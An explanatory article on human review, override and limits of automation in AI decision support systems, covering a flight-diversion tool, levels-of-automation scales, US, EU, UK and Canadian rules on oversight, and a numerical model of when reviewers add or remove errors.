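# AI systems that offer alternatives for high-impact decisions: review, override and limits on automation

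## How an AI system offers alternatives, and where a person can step in

A decision support system is a computer program that helps a person choose among courses of action. Hospitals, airlines, courts, welfare offices and armed forces use such systems, and many of the newer ones rely on artificial intelligence. The program takes in data, works out alternatives and shows them to an operator, the person who makes or approves the decision. The alternatives may appear as a full list, a short list or a single recommendation beside the current plan. Some of these decisions are high-impact, meaning they significantly affect people's rights or safety, or the systems and surroundings people depend on, though each law defines the term differently. The operator is often the last person who can stop a high-impact decision from going wrong, so it matters what the operator sees and what happens if nobody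 responds.

### A flight diversion, from data to action

When an aircraft cannot reach its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport, often quickly. For *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built a tablet tool for this decision and wrote flight-simulator scenarios in which professional pilots could use it. In one, based on a pilot's own experience, a power cut closes Hamburg airport when a flight from Sharm El Sheikh in Egypt is about an hour from landing there.

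The tool holds runway, weather and operational data for the surrounding airports, along with the flying time to each and the fuel that would remain on arrival. The pilot taps the type of emergency, which loads a set of criteria suited to it. The program then gives every airport *a* a score:

$$S(a) = \sum_i w_i \, s_i(a)$$

Here $s_i(a)$ is the airport's subscore on criterion *i* (remaining fuel, say) and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion. Each subscore is piecewise linear and steeper on the failing side, so an airport loses more by missing a criterion than it gains by beating it. The tool sorts the airports by score, marks up to three as recommended, and colours a cell yellow where an airport barely meets a criterion and red where it misses one. Pilots can edit the criteria and watch the ranking change. They then choose an airport and fly there themselves. The tool doesn't use machine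 learning, but it sums so many criteria that a pilot can hardly work out why one airport ranked above another. This is also the usual complaint about neural networks.

For the Hamburg flight, the top recommendation is Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. In the real event Hanover filled up, because every other aircraft bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to go. The score doesn't include traffic, so congestion can't lower Hanover's score, and adjusting the criteria doesn't change that. Berlin, which pilots in a preparatory focus group considered a valid choice, misses the top three because its weather is slightly worse. It is still in the table but isn't marked, so a pilot who reads only the marked rows compares options that were all selected by a calculation that ignores traffic.

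### The ten levels of automation

Engineers use a standard scale for how much of a decision the machine takes over. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators. Most later work uses the shortened wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The middle column below gives that wording, and the right-hand column applies each level to an imagined diversion system.

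| Level | The computer ... | In a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers no assistance: human must take all decisions and actions | Pilots work from charts, weather reports and the radio |
| 2 | offers a complete set of decision/action alternatives | Every reachable airport appears |
| 3 | narrows the selection down to a few | Three airports appear |
| 4 | suggests one alternative | One airport appears |
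| 5 | executes that suggestion if the human approves | The autopilot turns once a pilot presses "accept" |
| 6 | allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | The autopilot turns after a countdown unless a pilot cancels |
| 7 | executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | The aircraft turns, and a message tells the pilots |
| 8 | informs the human only if asked | The aircraft turns, and the pilots must ask why |
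| 9 | informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to | The aircraft turns, and the program determines whether to send a message |
| 10 | decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human | The aircraft turns, and the pilots have no part in it |

Only levels 2 to 4 offer alternatives and leave both the choice and the action to the operator. At level 2, the operator can still find the best option even if the machine cannot identify it. From level 3 upwards, the machine has already removed some options, and if the best one was among them, the operator cannot find it by comparing the rest, however carefully.

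At level 5, the system acts only if the operator approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator rejects the action during an interval called the veto window. If the pilots are busy with a fire warning and nobody touches the tablet, the aircraft carries on as before at level 5 but turns at level 6.

Real products often combine levels. The diversion tool is at both level 2 and level 3 because it shows the whole table and marks three rows. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which applied the ten levels to data-analysis software, describes a similar mixture in a design tool that offers several alternatives but contains a simpler module that suggests a single next step. Only five of the ten levels appeared in the software it reviewed.

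Other fields have shortened the scale, and the level numbers no longer match. On the original scale, a system at level 4 only suggests one alternative. For weapons, Sharkey's *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) uses five levels. A program lists targets for a person to choose from at level 2, needs approval for one target at level 3, and gives the person restricted time to veto at level 4. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) studies how far software developers let AI act for them, and at its level 4 the AI decides and acts by default, while the developer can veto. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI agents that companies build for themselves, borrows a scale on which the user at level 4 is an "approver", whom the agent consults only in specified risky situations. A claim that a system "runs at level 4" is therefore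 nearly meaningless without the name of the scale.

### Four functions that can be automated separately

Parasuraman and colleagues divide the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can set the level of automation for each function separately.

The diversion tool shows why the split is useful. Zhang and colleagues also built a version that makes no recommendations. During normal flight it flags possible constraints at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, and in an emergency it adjusts the flags. For example, a crosswind of 16 knots may not be flagged on an ordinary day but may be flagged after an engine failure. The pilot decides how to sort the table. Both versions heavily automate the gathering and analysis of data, and both leave the flying to the pilots. They differ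 only in how far they automate the selection of an option. A single scale of automation would place them close together, even though pilots reason forward from the facts with this version and backward from a proposed answer with the one that makes recommendations.

The split also helps to locate errors. In the Hamburg case, the ranking worked as designed, and the fault lay in the first function because the tool had no traffic data. A pilot who checked the recommendation against the table would have found that the two agreed. In its 2003 design standard, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises that automated systems should show when data are incomplete, missing or invalid. This helps when a weather report fails to arrive, but does little when the designers never thought of a factor. The operator's knowledge from outside the system is then the only check available.

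*You Shall Not Pass!* deliberately uses a single scale, because giving each task one level makes it possible to compare tasks as different as writing tests and mentoring colleagues. This is reasonable for a survey of working habits, but a single level leaves out too much detail to explain why a particular recommendation was wrong.

### Does more automation mean less control?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has a more basic criticism of the ten levels. They form a line with the human at one end and the computer at the other, so every step towards automation looks like a loss of human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) argues that this trade-off is false and puts automation and human control on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to approve it. Playing the piano involves low automation and high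 human control. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both. Shneiderman is interested in systems that are high on both, which the single line leaves out. One example is a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer incisions than an unaided hand could.

Both automation and human control can be excessive. An example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to switch to manual control. Shneiderman illustrates excessive human control with mistakes that a simple interlock prevents. One such interlock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a strain gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates this two-axis scheme and treats over-automation and over-control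 as separate risks.

The main criticism holds, because the levels describe who selects and who acts but not whether the operator understands the system, can steer it, or can get out of it. Shneiderman goes too far, though, in reading even the four-function model as saying that full automation is the goal. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design primarily by its effect on human performance, and they include the consequences of wrong decisions among their secondary criteria.

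An emergency landing in Colorado on December 20, 2025 illustrates the gap. A Beechcraft Super King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin lost pressure. According to Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, the aircraft's Autoland system engaged by itself, selected an airport, flew there and talked to air traffic control. That is about level 7 on the ten-level scale. But the pilots were conscious in their oxygen masks and chose to leave the system on. In a statement quoted in Sweeney and Ali's *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the aircraft's owner said they were ready to take back manual control if the system malfunctioned. If that account is right, the flight combined a great deal of automation with a fair amount of human control. The system also wrongly reported by radio that the pilot was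 incapacitated.

Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher's critique of the levels of automation, add a doubt from their own studies of complex process control. Such models have been of little use there in predicting how well people and machines perform together. The levels are good terms for describing a design, but finding out whether the design is safe requires testing it.

### The safeguards

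People can first step in when the system is tested before use. The FAA standard requires tests in normal operation and in the automation's failure modes, and a trial in a realistic setting with representative users. This trial is easy to skip, but it is the most important of these tests for a system that offers alternatives, because people given an accurate ranking can still make worse choices than they would have made alone.

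In review before action, a person examines the output before it takes effect. In September 2026 the FAA began using an AI planning tool in the airspace around Washington. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the agency's staff and local air traffic control leaders are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it. Responsibility for a decision is different from review, because a person can be responsible without having examined anything. AVweb's *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* describes AI agents, announced in October 2026, that evaluate responses to airline disruptions while human operators remain responsible for acting on them. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner calls a process "quasi-automation" when the human in it is merely a rubber stamp.

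An operator overrides a system by rejecting or replacing its recommendation. Choosing the second airport on a list of three is a mild form of override. The harder case is when none of the three is suitable. According to the FAA standard, problems arise when the automated options do not fit the situation and the user cannot go outside them. The system should therefore provide a means of override unless the user has no time to decide. Operators also need to be able to override a recommendation for reasons the program does not take into account. In another of the diversion scenarios, a passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the tool recommends Casablanca. Pilots in the focus group preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife, partly because they expected better medical care there.

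A veto window protects less than prior approval because it works only if the operator notices and understands the proposal before time runs out.

A fail-safe brings a system to a less harmful state when the system fails or nobody responds. For a train, that can mean stopping. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Autoland has to find a runway. Sweeney and Ali report that Autoland does not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems or has run out of fuel. A fail-safe is easier to provide in a benefits office, which can keep paying a claimant at the old rate until somebody has looked at the file.

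After a decision is made, the person affected can appeal by asking for it to be examined again, ideally by someone who did not make it and has the power to change it. Appeals suit decisions that an authority can reverse, such as refusing a benefit. They are of little use when a decision can't be reversed in time, as when a plane carrying a passenger with a heart attack has already landed in the wrong city.

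The remaining safeguard is an audit trail, which Shneiderman compares to civil aviation's flight data recorders in a later draft of the same paper. When a system offers alternatives, the trail has to record which options the system generated, dropped and showed, and which one the operator chose. If the log for the Hamburg flight held only the last entry, "diverted to Hanover", the diversion would look like a pilot's mistake. A fuller log would show that the system dropped Berlin from its recommendations because the weather there was slightly worse, and that traffic was never a criterion.

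Most of these safeguards depend on a person using the system's advice with judgment, but people can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Over-reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is wrong. For example, a pilot might follow a recommendation to fly to Hanover without considering the other traffic. Under-reliance means rejecting the advice when it is right, as the same pilot might do on the next flight if the Hanover decision turned out badly.

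## What laws and official rules require

The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada have official rules on human review of decisions that a computer makes or helps to make. Their rules differ in what a reviewer's presence changes. Under European and British data protection law, the special restrictions on automated decisions do not apply when a person takes a real part in the decision. Under the US rules for federal agencies and the EU's AI Act, having a reviewer does not affect whether a system falls into the strictly regulated class, with narrow exceptions in the EU. Canada sets the reviewer's role according to the possible harm.

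Suppose a benefits office uses a model to score how likely each claimant is to still be entitled to payments. A caseworker sees the score beside the file and decides whether the payments continue.

### Which decisions the rules cover

In the US, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out duties for agencies that put AI to "high-impact" uses in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). A use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or access to housing, credit, jobs or critical government services. The memorandum binds executive agencies, including independent regulators, but not private companies. It doesn't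 cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its risk management duties.

A use of AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so the rules still cover a benefits model when a caseworker signs off on the decision. They might not cover it if its output isn't a "principal" basis for that decision. Vought notes that AI can be part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the result. If the caseworker treats the model's score as one of a dozen documents in the file, the special duties don't apply.

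OMB presumes that an AI use is high-impact if it falls in one of 15 listed areas and the AI is a principal basis for the agency's action. The list includes continued eligibility for benefits, medical diagnosis, parole, sentencing, and the safety-critical functions of traffic control systems. That last category may cover the FAA's planning tool for the Washington airspace, despite the staff review. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

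The "principal basis" test spares minor tools a lot of paperwork, which is a reasonable aim, but its result depends on how operators behave, and an agency has to apply it before seeing them at work. An office can honestly describe a score as one input among many, then find a year later that busy caseworkers follow it almost every time. The score has then become the principal basis, even though the software hasn't changed. Vought's own account of risk also includes AI that "merely informs" a decision and cases where the people involved don't know how far the AI influenced them. However, the seven practices that OMB requires apply only to AI that meets the "principal basis" test.

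Another gap in M-25-21 is that it excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. It would probably not cover the diversion tool in the Hamburg example, even if a federal agency flew the aircraft. But a neural network without traffic data would have had the same fault.

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classifies an AI system as "high-risk" on either of two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Either the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or its use is listed in Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices, toys and lifts as examples for Annex I, and recruitment, creditworthiness, education, law enforcement, migration and the administration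 of justice for Annex III. Annex III also includes eligibility for public benefits.

The classification depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider that sells a general assistant as suitable for everything can't avoid the high-risk classification just by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of service. An organisation that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. This could happen to a benefits office that sets up an ordinary chatbot to judge entitlement.

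On human review, the guidelines are blunt. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the sentence that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The law firm Freshfields gives the reason, which is that a reviewer doesn't alter what the provider intends the system for. Review can still matter indirectly, because Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists the four conditions, any one of which can be enough:

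- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

How people use the output can help a provider show that one of these exemptions applies. But Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out that the exemptions are narrow. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and a model that scores individual claimants almost certainly profiles them. The Commission's guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

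Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Because of the word "solely", the right seems not to apply to a benefits office where a caseworker makes the decision.

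In December 2023 the Court of Justice made it much harder for a company to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the formal decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and passes it to banks. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and delete anything incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of the method, but kept the details as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions and it only prepared them. The court in Wiesbaden that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise applicants would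 have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA, which could, would not have had to.

This reasoning matters for any system that offers people alternatives. If the benefits office buys its scores from a contractor and caseworkers rarely depart from them, the contractor may be the one making the decisions. A ranked list could raise the same issue if operators nearly always choose the top entry, though the judgment dealt only with a single number. Whether an operator "draws strongly" on a system's output, or uses it as the "principal basis" for a decision, depends on what the operator does in practice, so records of how often operators override the system are legal evidence as well as a measure of safety.

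Parliament replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This has milder consequences than in the EU, because British organisations may automate most significant decisions as long as they inform the person, hear objections and provide human intervention on request. If a British office's human review is a sham, the decision is therefore usually still lawful with those safeguards in place. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

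Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019, and the government has revised it several times. It covers systems that assist or replace officials, including those that run on fixed rules. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Level I is for minor, brief and reversible effects, and level IV is for very serious, irreversible ones. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points and make the final decision.

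This is the only one of these schemes that openly matches the amount of human involvement to the stakes, but its scoring has a weakness. The levels change at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the maximum impact score, and a department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions gets a 15 per cent deduction. The questions about precautions include whether people can override the system, so promising that staff can do so may help a department avoid the requirement that a person decide. For example, a system that scores 55 per cent belongs at level III, where a person must decide, but the deduction moves it to level II, where this isn't required.

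### What the reviewer must be able to do

The AI Act has the most detailed answer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The system must enable the people in charge of oversight to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected results
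- remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system supplies information or recommendations for a person's decision
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

The first ability would have helped in the Hamburg case, because a pilot who knew about the missing traffic data would have had a reason to distrust the ranking. The second is weaker than it looks, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. The provider has to make that awareness possible, but Article 14 doesn't limit how often operators may follow wrong advice.

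Article 14 mainly concerns providers, who don't employ the caseworker. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A caseworker who needs a manager's permission to depart from the score lacks that authority, even if the software has an override function. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and softened a separate duty to give all staff a general understanding of AI. Organisations no longer have to ensure any particular level of understanding. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the specific duties in Article 26 remain.

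Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or a maximum caseload. "Necessary support" could include enough time, but a deployer can easily interpret it as requiring only a help desk. The articles also don't require the system to show which options it dropped. A system that offered a pilot three bad airports would technically meet the override requirement as long as the pilot could reject all three.

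OMB's approach is to require a process around the system. M-25-21 attaches seven minimum practices to every high-impact use.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce risks. An agency without access to the code or data can query the system and observe its outputs |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, expected benefit, data quality, costs and possible effects on rights. Someone in the agency who took no part in development reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it |
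| Continuing monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its setting, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Training | Train and assess operators on the particular system, so that they can interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight, intervention and accountability that suit the use, with a fail-safe where practicable |
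| Remedies or appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment on the use, where appropriate, and take account of what they say |

The list covers more of a system's life than Article 14 does, but it leaves the reviewer's powers vague. It doesn't mention automation bias or give the operator an explicit power to override. The FAA's design standard requires a trial with representative users, but the list's testing practice does not. Vought mentions watching people use the system only as one optional way to collect feedback, so an agency could comply without learning whether caseworkers decide better with the score.

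Under data protection law, the reviewer's abilities also determine whether a human made the decision at all. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK Act gives less detail on what counts as "meaningful" involvement. Anyone assessing it must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers may make regulations that decide the question for particular kinds of case. Heavy use of a score therefore counts against the claim that a person decided, but the Act sets no threshold.

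All of this is hard to enforce. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system, and that an outsider can't observe this ability. A regulator can check that an office appointed someone and held a training course, but a caseworker who reads every file and agrees with the score may leave much the same record as one who just clicks "accept". Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, concludes that only a provider's promise to pay when oversight fails can certify it. That seems too pessimistic, because an authority could plant cases with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to do so.

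### Who may override or stop the system

Article 14 gives the people in charge of oversight the power to override the system "in any particular situation". Taken literally, this should rule out an arrangement in which staff may reject only a fixed share of recommendations. How it applies to a time limit on vetoes is less clear, because Article 14 sets no minimum period. The test would be whether people can oversee the system "effectively" in the time allowed.

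The stop button must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. If the benefits office's computers treat a missing score as a failed check, halting the model would stop people's benefits.

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, which picks out a person from a distance, for example by matching a face on camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

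Article 26 partly fills the gap for police searches of recorded material. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, the police need authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They must get it beforehand or request it within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it. They don't need authorisation for the first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. In every case, the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. The word "solely" raises the same difficulty here as in the GDPR, because an officer who looks briefly at a match and agrees with it adds very little to the decision.

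M-25-21 is more explicit that some actions should not need human approval. In a footnote, Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately and automatically to prevent harm. Requiring a person to approve its activation "would not be practicable", but the agency must still work out suitable oversight and accountability. This exception is sound, but it covers only mechanisms that prevent harm and doesn't justify automating an ordinary decision to make it faster. The footnote also doesn't address false alarms. A mechanism that shuts down a water pump in half a second may prevent a flood on one day and cut off a hospital's water on another, so oversight has to happen in the design, testing and later review. Article 14 takes a similar position in more general terms by requiring oversight measures to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context.

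People affected by these decisions have some power to contest them, which comes mainly from data protection law rather than the AI Act's oversight articles. Article 26 of the Act requires a deployer to tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make decisions about them or help make them. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception in Article 22 of the GDPR, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state a point of view and contest the decision. British law requires similar safeguards for automated decisions generally. Canada's directive requires departments to tell people how they can challenge a decision. M-25-21 requires agencies to provide access to human review and appeal "when appropriate", and they may use their existing appeals processes. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who gets no appeal can't sue under it alone.

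### When use must end

The US memorandum has the clearest rule on when agencies must stop using an AI system. Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put the minimum practices in place. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. Agencies must also have a plan for suspending a high-impact system that performs badly until they have corrected it, and they must stop using the AI if they can't properly reduce its risks.

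One of the two ways around the rule is a waiver. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system if a written risk assessment finds that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons, as far as the law allows. The increased-risk ground makes sense for a system such as emergency warnings, where a slow approval step could lead to deaths. The "unacceptable impediment" ground is much looser, because an agency that has already dismissed the staff who did the work by hand can say with some truth that stopping the AI would halt its operations.

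The other way is to run a pilot, which is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable. People should be able to opt in and out when possible. A small trial limits how many people a bad system can hurt and is a good way to learn how operators behave, but the agency also knows least about the system's errors at this stage. Vought sets no maximum number of cases or months, so keeping a pilot limited depends largely on the chief AI officer's willingness to refuse an extension.

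Under the AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions, must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay. Public authorities also may not use a system that should be in the EU's register but is not. To support later investigation, deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for a benefits decision that reaches a court two years later, although other laws may require longer storage.

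The American and European rules require a system to be stopped for different reasons. An American agency has to stop using a system if it skipped the impact assessment, even when nobody has noticed any harm. A European deployer that has ignored its training duty is breaking the law, but it has to suspend the system only when it has reason to think the system poses a risk. Reviewers who approve everything are unlikely to notice a risk, so poor oversight can keep the system running.

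Article 22 of the GDPR makes certain decisions unlawful, and data protection authorities can order an organisation to limit or stop the processing behind them, but the article sets no general condition for switching a system off. Canada's directive addresses a practical obstacle to stopping, which is that an office may no longer be able to do the work without the system. At levels III and IV, departments must have contingency plans or a backup system in case the automated one is unavailable.

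### When the European duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act don't yet apply. Their requirements were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on July 27, 2026, moved those dates to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. It did not change the wording of the two articles. According to its preamble, the dates moved because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were late. The new dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards appear, so Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another extension.

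If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's requirements apply only once the system's design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a company that first sells a CV-ranking program in November 2027 may go on selling that version in 2029 without adding a way to override it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. If a benefits office buys its scoring model in 2027, its claimants may not have the protection of Article 14 for another three years.

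For some products, Article 14 may never apply in its present form. The amendment lets the European Commission limit several requirements, including human oversight, for certain Annex I products where other EU safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which ones. Machinery now comes under its own regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. Civil aviation already has separate rules, and the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed safety rules for the sector. Aviation law would therefore govern an automatic landing system, and Article 14 would not apply to it directly.

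Until December 2027, the main EU-wide protection for someone whose benefits or credit depend on a score is Article 22 together with the SCHUFA judgment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

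## Theory: when review lowers risk and when automation should be limited

None of these rules specifies how often a reviewer has to be right. They mostly assume that a competent person with the power to override makes decisions safer. That isn't always true, because a caseworker who checks a model's recommendations will catch some wrong ones but will sometimes replace a right one with a mistake.

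### Errors caught and errors added

Suppose that a share *e* of the system's recommendations is wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

The first term is the errors the reviewer missed, and the second is the errors the reviewer added. A mistake counts towards *d* only if the reviewer both notices it and picks a good answer instead. If the only answers are "pay" and "stop", a caseworker who rejects the wrong one has found the right one, but a pilot who rejects Hanover still has to pick a good airport from the rest.

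In an invented example of 1,000 benefits cases, the model gets 50 wrong (*e* = 5%). The reviewer corrects 30 of those (*d* = 60%) but also changes 38 of the 950 right answers to wrong ones (*f* = 4%). The reviewer catches most of the model's mistakes and leaves 96% of its right answers alone, but errors still rise from 50 to 58 because the model's right answers outnumber its wrong ones 19 to 1.

The review may still be worth having. Suppose the model's errors are mostly wrongful stops, while the reviewer's errors mostly let payments continue for an extra month. If the review prevents 30 wrongful stops and adds 38 extra monthly payments, it reduces total harm if a wrongful stop is more than about 1.27 times (38/30) as harmful as an extra month's payment.

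Engineers have long reasoned this way. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the costs and benefits of their decisions, and the likelihood of a failure. That likelihood is easy to overlook. The reviewer above lowers the number of errors only if the model is wrong in more than 6.25 per cent of cases. If an update cuts the model's error rate to 1 per cent, then in 1,000 cases the same reviewer fixes 6 of the 10 errors and spoils about 40 right answers. A real reviewer would probably step in less often as the model improved, so these figures are too pessimistic, but an office that upgrades its model cannot tell whether review still helps unless it retests its reviewers.

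The two rates also move together, since a more suspicious reviewer catches more errors and raises more false alarms. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a standard measure from signal detection theory to separate skill from suspicion:

$$\text{sensitivity} = z(d) - z(f)$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The reviewer in the example has a sensitivity of about 2.0. If every false alarm spoils a right answer, the same person could produce any of these results just by being more or less ready to step in:

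| The reviewer steps in | Right answers spoiled | Errors corrected | Errors left in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| only when very sure | 1% (about 10) | 37% (about 19) | 41 |
| as in the example | 4% (38) | 60% (30) | 58 |
| at the slightest doubt | 20% (190) | 88% (about 44) | 196 |

Only the reviewer who catches barely a third of the errors reduces the total number of errors. Moving from the first row to the second is worthwhile if missing an error is at least 2.5 times as bad as changing a right answer to a wrong one. Moving from the second to the third is worthwhile if it is about 11 times as bad. Missing a tumour could easily be more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm that leads only to a second scan. For many office decisions, it's doubtful that a missed error is that much worse, so the usual advice to "be more critical" could make things worse.

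A better remedy may be to review fewer cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for the fields that a program reads from a document. If *q* is the chance that a field is already correct, *r* the chance that it is wrong after review, *c* the cost of reviewing it and *L* the loss from an error, then review pays when

$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}$$

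In the benefits example *r* is 5.8 per cent, so reviewing every case wouldn't be worthwhile even if the reviewers worked for free and all errors were equally bad. But suppose the model can flag 200 doubtful cases that contain 40 of its 50 errors. A reviewer who sees only those corrects 24 errors and changes about 6 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves about 32 errors and takes a fifth of the work of reviewing every case. This assumes that the reviewer does as well on hard cases as on easy ones, and that the model flags the cases where it is likely to be wrong. The diversion tool couldn't have flagged Hanover as doubtful, and under this rule no one reviews errors made with high confidence. Reviewers should therefore also get a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

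### Crowded shifts and shared data

The 60 per cent can vary with the reviewer's workload. A reviewer with 600 cases in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, assuming no breaks. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as $V \times L \le C$, where *V* is the number of cases, *L* the time a proper check takes and *C* the reviewer's available time. If a proper check takes three minutes, the reviewer can check 160 cases properly, and the other 440 get a glance or nothing. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion can reduce the hours an examiner has for each application. After such promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

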